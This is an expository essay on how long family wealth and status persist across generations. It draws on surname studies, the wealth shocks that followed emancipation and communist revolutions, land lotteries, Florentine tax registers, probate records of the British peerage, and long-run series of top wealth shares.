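Solon's own explanation of the high surname figures does not need hidden luck. Suppose that 40 per cent of the variation in status lies between groups, such as ethnic groups, and 60 per cent between families within the same group. Each generation, a group keeps 80 per cent of its lead over other groups, but a family keeps only 30 per cent of its lead over the rest of its group. The correlation between parents and children is then

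0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5

In this model, comparing group averages gives 0.8, which measures how slowly groups converge, and linking parents to children gives 0.5, which measures how closely children resemble their parents. Both figures are correct. After five generations the correlation is 0.13, whereas multiplying repeatedly by 0.5 would give 0.03. Distant ancestors therefore matter more than the parent–child figure suggests in this model too, so the English results for grandparents cannot show which explanation is right.

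Torche and Corvalan found the same pattern in an American survey. Across twelve ethnic and racial groups, the elasticity of income was 0.84 between groups, 0.29 within them and 0.39 overall. When they kept only men of English, French, German, Irish and Italian origin, the elasticity between groups dropped to 0.30, slightly below the 0.34 within them. They argue that Clark found high persistence because he picked groups with very different histories, such as the descendants of enslaved Americans, or the Mapuche in Chile, who lost much of their land to settlers.

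This criticism applies less well to the English study. Most of the surnames that Clark and Cummins used, unlike Rothschild, reveal nothing about their bearers' wealth, so employers and teachers could not easily have used them to favour the rich families. The rich names were still over-represented at Oxford and Cambridge in 2010–12, and their lead there had shrunk at almost the same rate as their lead in wealth. This fits Clark's idea that a single underlying status affects many outcomes, but it would also fit a lasting regional or social advantage that the families shared.

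Clark's 2023 study of English lineages compares relatives in family trees instead of using surname averages. *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler, 2026) reviews it along with several similar studies. This research supports Clark's view that parent–child figures understate long-run persistence, but not his claim that status persists at a universal constant rate. Sebastian Braun and Jan Stuhler, for example, estimated from German families that underlying status persists at a rate of about 0.6.

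### Whose parents are in the average

Surname estimates also depend on how researchers draw their samples. Del Pizzo and colleagues linked American men in the 1940 census to their fathers in the 1920 census, and scored each man by the typical income of his occupation. The elasticity between fathers and sons was 0.39. It rose to 0.59 when they replaced each father's score with the average for everyone who had his surname in 1920. It fell to 0.29 when they instead took the surname averages from a separate 5 per cent sample, which left out most of the men's own fathers.

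Santavirta and Stuhler (2024), in *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, explain that surname estimates depend on whether the sample includes the fathers. If it does, small surname groups pull the estimate towards the ordinary parent–child figure. If it doesn't, the surname average reflects only more distant relatives and strangers, which biases the estimate towards zero. Studies differ widely in this respect, so their results are not directly comparable. Florence falls in between, because the 1427 survey covers the ancestors of some modern taxpayers but not of those whose families moved to the city later. Barone and Mocetti accept that the direction of the bias there is unclear.

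Del Pizzo and colleagues also suggest how to reconcile the high and low estimates. Parents pass on many traits, and some last much longer than others. If children inherit a fifth of their parents' lead in some trait, less than 1 per cent is left after three generations. If they inherit four fifths, the lead takes about twenty generations to shrink that much. Parent–child figures average over all the traits that affect income, while surname averages mostly reflect the lasting ones, which distant cousins still share. In the American data, race and place of residence were among the most persistent traits. In a Swedish study they cite, Dalman (2025) combined surnames with parent–child links and found that surname groups have a status of their own, which persists strongly across generations.

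On this account, a new fortune shrinks quickly at first and more slowly later, as Clark's model and Solon's example also imply, so no single rate describes a family's decline. Any advantage that remains after several centuries lies in the most persistent traits.

### How much of the English lead survived

Even at an elasticity of 0.75, a hundredfold lead shrinks to about 10 per cent above the norm after thirteen or fourteen generations. This agrees with Clark's remark, quoted in *Social Mobility and The Son Also Rises* (Reeves and Venator, 2014), that mobility erases most traces of an initial advantage within ten or fifteen generations.

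In the English sample as a whole, average wealth fell from about seven times the norm among people who died in 1858–87 to about one and a half times among those who died in 1994–2012. Part of this fall reflects a change in the mix of rich and poor surnames, as the richer names' share of deaths fell from about 60 per cent to 37 per cent. The trend is clearer within the groups that Clark and Cummins labelled rich and prosperous.

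| Generation | Rich names | Prosperous names |
|---|---|---|
| First (deaths 1858–87) | 187 times the norm | 21 times |
| Second | 27 times | 12 times |
| Third | 10 times | 5 times |
| Fourth | 5 times | 3.4 times |
| Fifth (deaths 1999–2011) | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |

The rich names lost about 98 per cent of their relative wealth in four generations but were still well above average. The early multiples are rough, because they depend on the £5 that Clark and Cummins assumed for people without probate. The rate of decline is more reliable, because the elasticity was similar (0.71 instead of 0.74) when they estimated it only from the proportion of each group whose estates needed probate.

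Growth in numbers did not make up for the loss either. About 58 adults with the rich and prosperous surnames died each year in the first period and 40 in the last, while the population grew.

Their share may have fallen by less than the table suggests. Its multiples are geometric averages, so one cousin who kept the main estate barely raises them, and they leave out daughters' descendants and gifts that parents made during their lives. The share may also have fallen by more, because the early valuations left out land and so understate how far ahead landed families began. A constant share remains implausible for the surname groups themselves, but these problems prevent a precise estimate of how much the original owners' heirs lost.

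Surname averages also cannot separate the effects of money, schooling and connections, because rich families passed on all three together. Better evidence on this comes from families that suddenly lost or gained a fortune while their other circumstances stayed much the same.

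## Family records after fortunes are suddenly lost or won

In 1860 about half of all wealth in the American South consisted of enslaved people. After emancipation, their former owners received no compensation outside Washington, D.C., though most kept their land. The median white Southern household's wealth was 38 per cent lower in 1870 than in 1860, and wealth at the 90th percentile was 75 per cent lower.

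### Slaveholders' sons and grandsons

In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) used census records to find out whether the loss reached the next two generations. They compared white Southern families at the same percentile of national wealth in 1860 who held different amounts of that wealth in slaves. A family with fewer slaves might have had more land, livestock or shop stock. They could match only a third of listed slaveholders to the census, so their main comparison relies on surnames. It treats rich families as likely slaveholders if people with their surname owned more slaves than was usual in the county.

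Among the richest families, fathers with slaveholding surnames had up to 15 per cent less wealth in 1870 than fathers without them who had been equally rich. Surnames are only a rough guide to who owned slaves, and after allowing for this, Ager and colleagues estimate the loss for an actual slaveholder at about 38 per cent. If fathers passed on nothing but money, sons with slaveholding surnames should still have been 5 to 8 per cent behind in 1900. Instead they had caught up, and those from the richest tenth of families were 5 to 15 per cent ahead. By 1940 the grandsons were more likely than their counterparts to have attended high school and to hold white-collar jobs, although most did not work in better-paid occupations. In the version published in 2021, Ager and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the sons "almost entirely recovered" and the grandsons drew level.

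The main weakness is that the 1900 census did not record wealth, so Ager and colleagues assigned each son the typical 1870 wealth of people with his occupation in his county or state. Two Georgia shopkeepers therefore count as equally rich, even if one inherited his building and the other rents. The same proxy does detect the fathers' losses in 1870, but it would miss a reduced inheritance that did not change a son's occupation. The links between censuses also cover only about one man in five.

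### Recovery compared with whom

"Recovery" here means catching up with the sons of equally rich Southerners, whose own position may have fallen. Suppose two families each have 50 times the typical fortune, and one loses a third of it. If the loss doesn't affect the next generation and the elasticity is 0.4, the sons of both families typically have about 5 times the typical fortune. By this test, the family that lost a third has fully recovered, even though both families have lost nine tenths of their relative wealth.

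Wealth rankings do not always show losses, either. Fathers above the 95th percentile lost large sums between 1860 and 1870 but did not fall in the national ranking relative to comparable families, because the gaps between fortunes at the top are so wide.

Ager and colleagues also compared Southerners with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. The table shows both comparisons, with the gaps converted from logarithms to percentages.

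| Generation | Likely slaveholders, against equally rich Southerners | Other Southerners, against equally rich Northerners |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers, 1870 | Up to 15 per cent less wealth | About 40 to 60 per cent less wealth |
| Sons, 1900 | No clear gap, or a small lead | About 12 to 26 per cent less wealth |
| Grandsons, 1940 | More schooling, similar income in most cases | 6 to 10 per cent less income |

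The right-hand column is closer to a measure of share because it compares Southern families with people outside the South. The Southern families made up much of the lost ground but were still behind eighty years later. The extra penalty for slaveholders had gone by 1900, so Ager and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the weakness of Southern farming and the rise of Northern manufacturing.

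In *People versus Places*, Shiue and Keller (2025) found a similar split between families and regions after China's Ming dynasty fell in 1644. Elite families in central China lost influence at once, but their descendants regained elite status under the Qing dynasty. The areas that suffered the most destruction did not recover in the same way. A family could therefore return to the top of local society in a region that now had less influence in the empire.

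### How the sons caught up

Ager and colleagues doubt that inherited talent explains the recovery, because they compared families who had been equally rich, and the pattern held after they allowed for differences between surnames. Experience of running plantations is also an unlikely explanation, because sons recovered in counties that grew little cotton and in urban counties, where fathers with slaveholding surnames had lost up to 35 per cent. Slaveholders also did not have noticeably fewer children to share what was left.

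That leaves connections, which Ager and colleagues consider the most likely channel, though they could not isolate it. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, and into ones that had lost less than their own. This evidence is indirect, because the study infers a wife's background from her first name, age and state of birth. Local histories describe how such ties worked. In Greene County, Georgia, for example, Edward Copelan, whose planter family had lost much of its wealth, took a job as a clerk and later prospered as a merchant.

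Historians disagree about how widely planter families entered the new industries. Dwight Billings found that more than 60 per cent of mill owners in North Carolina's growing textile industry came from prominent planter or other farming families. But according to a 1921 study of 254 Southern industrialists, also cited by Ager and colleagues, about 80 per cent of new wealth went to people whose parents had owned no slaves. Slaveholders made up 21 per cent of white Southern households in 1860, so by the 1921 estimate their children got a share of the new wealth roughly in proportion to their numbers. Their parents had held well over half of the old wealth, since slaves alone made up about half of it. This would be a clear case of dilution, though most slaveholders' sons could still have regained a respectable position.

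Politics may also have helped the planters recover. Southern landowners lobbied for vagrancy laws that restricted freed workers' movement, and for laws that gave landlords first claim on their tenants' crops. To the extent that these laws restored planters' incomes, the recovery did not come from open competition.

Losing property does sometimes harm the next generation. Ager and colleagues cite research which found that, in the British Cape Colony, slaveholders who received less compensation had sons who died younger.

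### Old elites under communism

The Chinese Communists also took the land, and for a time they restricted the schooling and careers of the old elite's children. Alberto Alesina and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence through Revolutions*, found that these measures made the population more equal in the short run. Yet people whose grandparents belonged to the pre-revolutionary elite now earn about 16 per cent more than others and have about 11 per cent more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues point to knowledge and values that families passed on, and to kinship networks that survived the revolution.

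A 16 per cent lead in income does not restore a landlord's former position. If a family had ten times the typical income before the revolution and its grandchildren have 1.16 times, it has kept less than 2 per cent of its original lead. The grandchildren are above average again, but the income figure does not measure their share of China's wealth. Surveys within China also miss the families of landlords who fled abroad.

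The Chinese Communist Party could close some careers to the old elite more easily than others. *Revolution, Reform, and Status Inheritance* uses a survey of several generations in Chinese cities between 1949 and 1996. Under Mao, the party kept the old elite out of its own ranks and related administrative careers. Some of these families still passed on one type of elite status to a surprising degree, which suggests that they kept advantages the party could not confiscate.

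Market reform then changed who was rich. In *From workers to capitalists in less than two generations*, Yang, Novokmet and Milanovic (2019) studied the richest 5 per cent of China's urban population. In 1988 this group was mainly senior officials, clerical staff and workers; by 2013 professionals and business owners had replaced them. The surveys sampled different households each time, so Yang and colleagues could not tell how many of the new business owners were the children of officials or the grandchildren of landlords.

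*Social Mobility and Political Regimes* (Bukowski, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses surnames to compare social mobility in Hungary under communism and in the market economy that followed. Underlying status persisted at a rate of 0.6 to 0.8 per generation, just as strongly under communism as after it. Descendants of the eighteenth-century nobility were still privileged in 1949 and later. The political elite, however, changed quickly and sharply during the transition. Social standing and political power thus changed at very different speeds, so persistence in one is poor evidence of persistence in the other. The grouping objection to surname estimates applies here too, and because the study begins in 1949, it provides little evidence of how much the nobles had already lost.

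### Land and oil by chance

Random windfalls are a cleaner test of the role of money, because the winners are no better educated or connected than the losers. In 1832 Georgia held a lottery for land it was taking from the Cherokee, and nearly every adult white man in the state took part. Winners received land worth about as much as the median man's total wealth. *Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie 2013) traced the winners' descendants through the census over nearly fifty years.

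Winners had slightly more children than losers but did not send them to school more. As adults, winners' sons were no richer than losers' sons, earned no more and were no more likely to be literate. Winners' grandchildren did no better at school. The prize seems to have lasted longer for the winners themselves. In *Up from Poverty?*, Bleakley and Ferrie found that winners were still richer on average in 1850, although the poorest winners were about as poor as the poorest losers.

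The winners' extra share of Georgia's wealth had vanished by the next generation, although nobody confiscated it, as Clark and Cummins's model predicts for wealth that comes from luck. The prize was only the size of a median fortune, which a family could easily spend or divide among several children. A fortune a thousand times larger might well last longer, since its owners could live on a small part of the income, but no lottery has tested that.

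Villarreal (2025) studied oil windfalls among the Creek Freedmen of Oklahoma, Black landholders descended from people whom members of the Creek Nation had enslaved. Oil companies struck oil on some of their plots and not on others, in a pattern unrelated to the owners' earlier circumstances. Villarreal linked maps of the plots and drilling records to the censuses of 1910 to 1940. The windfalls had only modest effects on the assets families accumulated, but young people in the families that received them were less likely to work and stayed in school longer.

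Money can therefore increase schooling when poverty has kept children out of school. Georgia's white farmers may have been less constrained by poverty, or may have had less use for schooling in the 1830s. In both places, though, the windfall did little to create lasting wealth.

Money plays a larger role in modern records. Ager and colleagues cite several studies in which gifts and bequests explain much of the resemblance between the wealth of parents and children. Among Swedish adoptees, who do not share their adoptive parents' genes, the correlation between their wealth and their adoptive parents' wealth was 0.27, not far below the usual Swedish range of 0.3 to 0.4. These studies measure wealth directly, often while the children still hold what they received. In the Civil War study, Ager and colleagues had to infer the sons' wealth from their jobs, so they may have missed part of this effect.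 Bleakley and Ferrie did look at the sons' wealth in Georgia, so the same explanation does not apply there.

### Florence without a shock

Families also rose and fell in wealth without confiscations or lotteries. Belloc, Drago and colleagues linked households in Florence's property-tax registers for 1427, 1457 and 1480 in *Multigenerational Transmission of Wealth* (2023). The later registers often name a man's father and grandfather, so Niccolo, son of Bartolomeo, son of Sandro Bandini, can be traced back to Sandro himself. A list of the city's largest lenders in 1403 adds a fourth generation, but it can be linked to the registers only by surname.

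The correlation between the wealth ranks of fathers and sons was about 0.48 in both periods, somewhat higher than in modern Sweden. A father at the 95th percentile in 1427 typically had a son at about the 71st in 1457. About a third of sons whose fathers were in the richest tenth were also in it, compared with 7 to 12 per cent of other sons.

Belloc and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between grandfathers and grandsons, compared with the 0.24 or so expected if only fathers mattered. They favour an inherited underlying status as the explanation, partly because the correlation remained when the grandfather was probably too old to have known his grandson. But the samples are too small to settle this. Only 223 men, about one household in eighteen, could be linked to their grandfathers, and the estimate for the older grandfathers alone could be due to chance.

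Occupation and neighbourhood explained almost none of the persistence of wealth between fathers and sons. Connections seem to have mattered more, and could help new families rise as well as protect old ones. Families that had recently joined the city's marriage network changed rank more than others, at least in the first period, while wealth persisted more strongly where both father and grandfather had held political office.

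Belloc and colleagues ranked households by real estate, the only asset recorded in all three registers, so their figures leave out fortunes in trade and banking. They used ranks to avoid converting values between dates, but ranks cannot show whether families that kept their place also kept their share of wealth.

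## Probate records of the British landed aristocracy

Early British probate valuations left out land, the one asset that all the Florentine registers covered. Probate is still the best record of how a ruling class fared through an industrial revolution, because national records begin in 1858 and the class is easy to trace. Only one person at a time can hold a hereditary peerage, a title such as duke, earl or baron that usually gave its holder a seat in the House of Lords. By the eighteenth century, great landowners also left their estates to the eldest son, so whoever held the title usually held most of the family fortune.

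### The peerage before 1880

Rubinstein, in *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century*, counts 327 peers who sat in the House of Lords of 1830 in their own right, including 23 dukes and 160 barons. Another 44 represented the peers of Ireland and Scotland. Van Coppenolle, in *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons*, writes that a few established families also dominated nineteenth-century politics in the Commons.

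The government surveyed landownership in 1873, and John Bateman later corrected the results. By his count, about 400 peers and peeresses owned 5.7 million acres, roughly a sixth of England and Wales. Rubinstein places the great landowners among the richest people in Britain until the First World War.

Few industrialists joined the aristocracy at first. Between 1780 and 1880 the Crown created 400 to 500 peerages. Rubinstein finds that, excluding the heads of the judiciary, no more than about 20 went to people who had made their money in middle-class occupations. In 1856 Edward Strutt, a cotton master, became the first manufacturer to receive a peerage. Status and religion kept industrialists out as much as money did, so the list of peers doesn't measure how fast industrial fortunes were growing. But early industrialisation does not seem to have impoverished the landowners. Farmland prices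 rose for most of the first three quarters of the nineteenth century, and the economic historian Peter Lindert found that titled families and merchants grew richer relative to the middle class during the industrial revolution.

### The older account of decline

The standard histories, including F. M. L. Thompson's *English Landed Society in the Nineteenth Century* (1963) and David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), date the aristocracy's decline from the 1870s. American wheat, foreign wool and refrigerated food lowered British farm prices, and rents fell too. Thompson found that many landowners' farm incomes fell steeply in the fifteen or twenty years after 1878, some by half. On his figures, by the 1920s land yielded about 3 per cent a year and securities 7 or 8 per cent, and a quarter of private land had changed hands.

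Taxes also reduced aristocratic fortunes. In 1894 a Liberal government introduced a new estate duty with a top rate of 8 per cent, which had risen to 80 per cent by 1950. Cannadine adds that ideals of honour and public service kept aristocrats from matching the new plutocrats. If so, they lost ground partly because they were unwilling, rather than unable, to copy the industrialists.

The same historians also describe many landed families that survived. John Beckett estimated that in 1980 half of the large landowners still held all or much of the core estate their families had owned a century before. Thompson later doubted the story of collapse, remarking in his 1989 address *English Landed Society in the Twentieth Century* that people had thought the landed order was dying dozens of times, but it had not died. Much of this work relies on the papers of particular families, often the grandest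 ones, so it is hard to tell how typical the ruined or surviving families were.

### Three thousand estates

Bond and Morton (2021), in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth 1858-2018*, searched probate records for all 4,014 hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018 and found valuations for 3,074. The others may have had their property in Scotland, Ireland or a trust, or left too little to need probate. Bond and Morton adjusted each estate for prices, to see whether peers became poorer, and separately for GDP per head, to see whether they fell behind the rest of the country.

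*The British aristocracy*, published in The Conversation, summarises the results. The average estate was worth more than £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War, and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. Real income per head in Britain grew roughly fivefold over the whole period, so the average estate shrank by about 85 per cent relative to the average income.

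The recent recovery also depends on a few very large estates. The average is based on only about nineteen valuations a year, and it jumped to £70 million in 2016. Peers below the top of the group shared little in the recovery, but few of them were poor, and the median peer left at least £1 million in modern money in every decade.

Bond and Morton's first study dates the serious decline from the Second World War, while their later analysis of the same records puts its start soon after the First. The dates can be reconciled because peers who inherited after about 1922 left much smaller estates than their predecessors, but most of them did not die until the 1930s or later. The average estate did not shrink during the farm depression of the late nineteenth century in either analysis.

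The addition of new peers also masked some of the early losses. From the 1880s governments ennobled brewers, bankers and newspaper owners, and nearly half of the peerages created between 1880 and 1945 went to businessmen. They were much richer than the older landed peers, and kept the average up between the wars while the older families were already losing ground. An average over all peers, like a top share, can therefore stay high while the original families decline. In The Conversation, Bond and Morton describe the peerage as a closed shop that kept pace with the rich without newcomers, but their own finding about business peers contradicts this for the interwar years.

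According to *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), the published version of the study, families with peerages created after 1884, including the business families, started out richer than the older peerage families but lost wealth faster until the difference disappeared. This counts against the theory that disdain for commerce ruined the landed families, because under that theory the heirs of brewers and bankers should have done better.

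The top 1 per cent's share of wealth also fell over the twentieth century, from 73 to 20 per cent by the economic historian Neil Cummins's estimate. In most years the average peer left several times as much as the average member of the top 1 per cent owned, and Bond and Morton found no downward trend in that ratio.

In Bond and Morton's statistical model, a halving of the top 1 per cent's share of wealth is associated with a fall of about two thirds in peers' estates relative to income per head. Peers may therefore have lost somewhat more than other rich people. But part of the difference may come from the measures used. Bond and Morton compare peers' estates with incomes but the top 1 per cent's wealth with all wealth, and total wealth fell relative to income in the decades after 1914.

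### What the valuations left out

Bond and Morton found no link between peers' estates and the price of farmland. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value between the late nineteenth century and the early twentieth, while the average estate grew in real terms. They conclude that peers had moved much of their money out of land before the agricultural depression began.

The records are too incomplete to support that conclusion. Until 1894 probate valuations left out land. After that they included land that its owner was free to sell, but most great estates were under a strict settlement. This was an agreement, usually made when the heir came of age or married, that he would hold the estate for life and pass it on intact. Valuations did not cover settled land until 1926, and Bond and Morton exclude it even after that to keep the series consistent. Their figures therefore omit most of the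 land, which was the asset whose price fell.

Suppose a peer has £1 million of settled land and £200,000 of other property in 1875. By 1900 the land has lost half its value, and the other property has grown to £300,000. The family's wealth has fallen by a third, from £1.2 million to £800,000, but the probate valuation, which covers only the other property, has risen by half. Bond and Morton reply that rents from settled land became the heir's personal property, so a long slump should eventually reduce his estate. That effect would be slow and partial, however. Probate also does not list the assets in an estate, so nobody can check how far peers had diversified.

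Comparing peers' estates with GDP per head also leaves out the share they lost through population growth. The estates roughly kept pace with GDP per head during the farm depression, but the population of Great Britain grew by more than half between 1871 and 1911. If total wealth grew in line with GDP, a fortune that only kept pace with GDP per head lost more than a third of its share of national wealth over those four decades.

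The older historians may therefore be right that landed families lost share from the 1870s, and Bond and Morton may also be right that peers' other property held up until much later. A proper test would compare landed and business fortunes year by year, but only the business side is feasible. Probate covers business fortunes fairly well because they consisted largely of personal property. The Economic History Society's *Occupational Wealth Estimates from Probate Data, 1858-1908* describes a pilot study that has already gathered records of 644,147 estates from 1861 to 1881, with their owners' occupations. Rubinstein's figures imply that about 500 men died as millionaires between 1880 and 1945, and that only a tenth of them were the newly ennobled businessmen.

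There is no such series for land. Bateman's figures describe a single moment, and Rubinstein used them to estimate the estates of only the 29 richest landed peers. The evidence from before 1858 is worse, because church courts across the country kept separate probate records and the official valuations did not distinguish between fortunes above £1 million. The share that landowners lost to the first generations of mill owners is therefore unknown.

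### Coal, ground rents and heiresses

Landowners could profit from industrial growth without building factories. From the eighteenth century many peers mined the coal under their estates, and others developed docks, railways and towns on their land.

The Grosvenor family did best of all. They owned once almost worthless land in west London that became Mayfair, Pimlico and Chelsea. The head of the family became a baron in 1761 and Duke of Westminster in 1874, and the first duke left an estimated £14 million in 1899, when he was probably the richest man in Britain. Rubinstein puts that at about £1 billion in the money of the late 1990s, when the family was worth some £4 billion. The fortune had therefore quadrupled in real terms in a century, but the British economy had grown about sixfold, so even the family usually given as the example of lasting aristocratic wealth had become poorer relative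 to the economy.

Other families married into new money. In 1895 the ninth Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, heiress to an American railway fortune, and Thompson argues that the match rescued the Churchill family's finances. Such marriages keep titled families rich, but they are weak evidence that the original fortunes kept their share of wealth, because the new money was made by other families.

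Titles also helped their holders become company directors. *Taking the Lord's Name in Vain* examines English and Welsh banks that appointed lords and members of Parliament as directors between 1879 and 1909. The appointments did not raise the return on the banks' shares, so whatever the lords gained came more from their rank than from any banking skill that shareholders could detect.

Some landowners happened to have coal seams or London streets on their land. An owner of wheat fields in Lincolnshire could only sell land and buy something better, but strict settlements restricted such sales. These settlements protected estates from gamblers and spendthrifts, but they also kept families' wealth in land just as better investments appeared. Parliament gave life owners much wider powers to sell from 1882, but farmland prices were already falling by then. This is one of the clearer cases of owners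 who could not move their wealth into the best investments, although their own families had created the obstacle.

### How much wealth the families hid

Rich families had far more reason to conceal wealth in 1950 than in 1900. Cummins (2019), in *Hidden Wealth*, used four steps to estimate how much they concealed.

1. He took the 1,500 richest rare surnames among people who died between 1892 and 1920, when death duties were low, and treated their declared wealth as accurate.
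2. He projected that wealth forward at the average return on capital after income tax, and deducted losses from the Second World War.
3. He added up what people with those surnames later declared at death, together with the death duties they had paid.
4. He counted any shortfall as hidden, whether the family had used a legal trust, gifts to children or an illegal offshore account.

These families hid little of their wealth between the 1920s and the 1940s. The hidden share was about 6 per cent in the 1920s and 1 per cent in the 1930s, and in the 1940s they declared more than projected. The hidden share then rose to 26 per cent in the 1950s and 32 per cent in the 1970s, before falling to 21 per cent after 1980. Concealment therefore cannot explain the losses before 1950. The largest came around the First World War, when the wealth that people with these surnames left at death fell by 57 per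 cent in real terms.

Later estimates of the hidden share of inheritances range from about 20 per cent in the 2021 version of *Hidden Wealth* to 35 per cent in *The hidden wealth of English dynasties, 1892–2016* (Cummins 2022). On the 2022 figures, concealment accounts for at least 28 per cent of the apparent fall in the top 1 per cent's share of wealth, measured across surname dynasties.

Cummins presents these figures as minimums, but they rest on the strong assumption that the families replaced whatever they spent of their inherited wealth with new earnings. If they had run down their fortunes by 1 per cent a year, they would have been about 40 per cent poorer by 1970 than projected, which would account for the entire gap without any hiding. Cummins does have separate evidence that some of the money still exists. Surnames with more missing wealth appear more often in leaked lists of offshore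 accounts, and people with those names live in more expensive postcodes and attend Oxford and Cambridge more often, even after he allows for declared wealth.

A single valuation can be misleading, as in the case of the Grosvenors. The second duke's estate, probated in 1953, came to about £106 million in 2015 prices, roughly a tenth of what his grandfather had left, and four fifths of it was due in tax. But most of the family's money was in a trust. For peers in general, concealment on the scale Cummins estimates is too small to explain the whole decline. Even if they hid 35 per cent of their wealth after 2008 and none in the 1900s, their average fortune still fell by about three quarters relative to the average income.

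Taxes alone could have caused most of the aristocracy's losses. Cummins calculated that a fortune of £1 billion in 1920, earning the average return, would have grown to £223 billion by 1992 if its owners spent nothing and hid nothing. Wartime losses reduce that to £59 billion, the top rate of tax on investment income then reduces it to £0.9 billion, and death duties to less than £0.2 billion. The yearly tax on income reduced fortunes far more than the death duties that aristocrats complained about, because its effect compounded. Unless he found a way not to pay these taxes, even an heir who had copied the best industrial investor in Britain would have seen his share of wealth fall.

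### The loss of political power

The peers' political power began to decline well before their wealth did. The reform of 1867 extended the vote to unskilled workers in the towns. *The political consequences of franchise extension* (Berlinski and Dewan, 2011) found that the reform affected electoral competition and the choice of candidates. The reform raised the number of voters by 97 per cent, which roughly halved the weight of every existing vote. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that raised taxes on the rich. The Parliament Act of 1911 then took away the Lords' power to block money bills and limited them to delaying most other bills.

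Aristocratic families kept an advantage in the elected House of Commons for much longer. *Estimating Peerage Effects* (Besley, Dann and colleagues, 2025) matched about 10,500 members elected since the 1830s to the family trees of the peerage. Members with a titled parent or grandparent first won a seat at an average age of about 36, compared with 44 for other members. The gap is about half as large between members of the same parliament with similar education and occupations. Titled descent also raised a member's chance of sitting in the cabinet by about 3 percentage points, mostly because an early start brought seniority.

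Over the whole period, 23 per cent of both Conservative and Liberal members had such connections, compared with only 2 per cent of Labour members. Part of the aristocracy's decline in the Commons therefore came from Labour replacing the Liberals as one of the two main parties, which could happen without aristocrats losing contests inside their own party.

Taxation connected the peers' power to their wealth. The top rate of death duty doubled to 40 per cent within a decade of the Parliament Act, and the House of Lords might have resisted the increase if it had kept its old veto. But it had let the duty of 1894 pass, and the First World War led many governments to tax the rich more heavily, so the peers might have paid the higher rate anyway. A family might rebuild a fortune by reinvesting, but the peers could not regain power that way. Average estates recovered somewhat from the 1980s, while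 the peers' hereditary role in Parliament continued to shrink.

A 1999 Act removed all but 92 hereditary peers from the House of Lords, and the last of them lost their seats on 29 April 2026. According to the House of Lords Library, 29 of the 85 who remained that March received life peerages, which allow them to return but cannot be inherited.

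## National records of wealth concentration in war and peace

The British peers declined while the top 1 per cent's share of wealth was also falling, so some of the causes must have affected the rich in general. National series of top wealth shares help to identify these causes and to test the best-known theory of wealth concentration. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate in peacetime because the return on capital, *r*, exceeds the growth rate, *g*. He held that two world wars, inflation, depression and high taxes reversed this process for a time, but that it resumed around 1980.

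### How researchers estimate top shares

Most of the long series start from the estates of people who died in a given year. Because the dead are older on average than the living, researchers often use the estate multiplier method, multiplying each estate by the number of living people it represents, based on death rates. *Top Wealth Shares in the UK over more than a Century* (Alvaredo, Atkinson and Morelli, 2017) reports that in 1968 the estate of a British man aged 85 or over represented about four living men, and that of a man under 25 represented 1,102. It also finds that the method makes little difference to British top shares for much of the period. People who leave no tax record are a bigger problem. In 2005–06 the statistics covered 273,043 estates, but 577,113 adults died, so researchers had to estimate what the others owned.

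Another method is to infer wealth from investment income. If a taxpayer reports $20,000 of interest and bonds pay 2 per cent, the researcher assumes that the taxpayer owns $1 million of bonds. Researchers also ask households directly what they own, but these surveys often miss the very rich. For the centuries before modern taxes and surveys, historians use local registers of taxable property.

### Italy and Germany before 1800

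Alfani (2017), in *The top rich in Europe in the long run of history*, followed the richest tenth of households in several Italian states. Just before the Black Death, they owned about the same share of wealth as the richest tenth of Europeans did in 2010 (64 per cent). The plague arrived in 1347 and killed about half of Europe's population. Afterwards, the share held by the richest tenth in these states fell by 15 to 20 percentage points. It did not return to its old level until after 1650, but by 1800 it had reached about 77 per cent.

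In *Inequality in history*, Alfani (2024) gives two main reasons for the fall. Workers became scarce, so wages rose and more people could afford property. Families also divided their estates among several heirs, so the many deaths broke up large fortunes and put unwanted land on the market.

Later plagues did not have this effect. The plague of 1630 killed about 35 per cent of people in northern Italy, but wealth continued to concentrate. By then many rich families had entailed their property, which helped them keep their share of wealth by obliging each heir to pass on most of the estate intact. Wages did not rise either. Merchants who faced more successful Dutch and other northern rivals moved their money from manufacturing into land, which reduced the demand for workers and put more land in fewer hands.

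Germany suffered both plague and the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48. Its Gini index of wealth fell from just under 0.68 around 1600 to 0.59 in 1700, on a scale from 0 (all households own the same amount) to 1 (one household owns everything). Alfani and his co-authors compared Germany with a state in north-western Italy that had a similar plague but little fighting, and attributed most of the fall to the war. They know of no other medieval or early modern war that reduced inequality.

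Wars usually increased inequality, because governments paid for them with taxes that fell hardest on the poor. Around 1550 the Republic of Venice took 5.4 to 6 per cent of the income of the poorest tenth in tax, but only 3.9 to 4.4 per cent from the richest twentieth. By 1750 the rates were about 10 per cent and 7 per cent.

Wealth became more concentrated even while Italian economies stagnated, so growth cannot have been the cause. Piketty's theory predicts rising concentration in these conditions, since slow growth widens the gap between the return on capital (*r*) and the growth rate (*g*). Taxes and inheritance law could also explain it, and the Italian records are not enough to separate these causes.

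### Industrialisation before 1914

France has unusually good records for the nineteenth century because its revolutionary government began taxing estates of every size in 1791. In *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy*, Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal collected Parisian returns for ten years between 1807 and 1902 and linked them to later official tables. The richest 1 per cent of people who died in France left 43 per cent of all wealth in 1807, 48 per cent in 1867 and 55 per cent in 1913. In Paris the rise was later and steeper, from 53 per cent in 1867 to 72 per cent in 1913. Until 1902 children paid only 1 per cent tax on inheritances, so taxes did little to slow accumulation. The national figures before 1902 are less certain than the Parisian ones because they depend on assumptions about how many of the largest French estates were in Paris.

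In Britain the top 1 per cent's share of estates was higher than in France, but it was not rising. It was 69.2 per cent in 1895, the first year of Alvaredo and colleagues' series, and 67.3 per cent in 1914.

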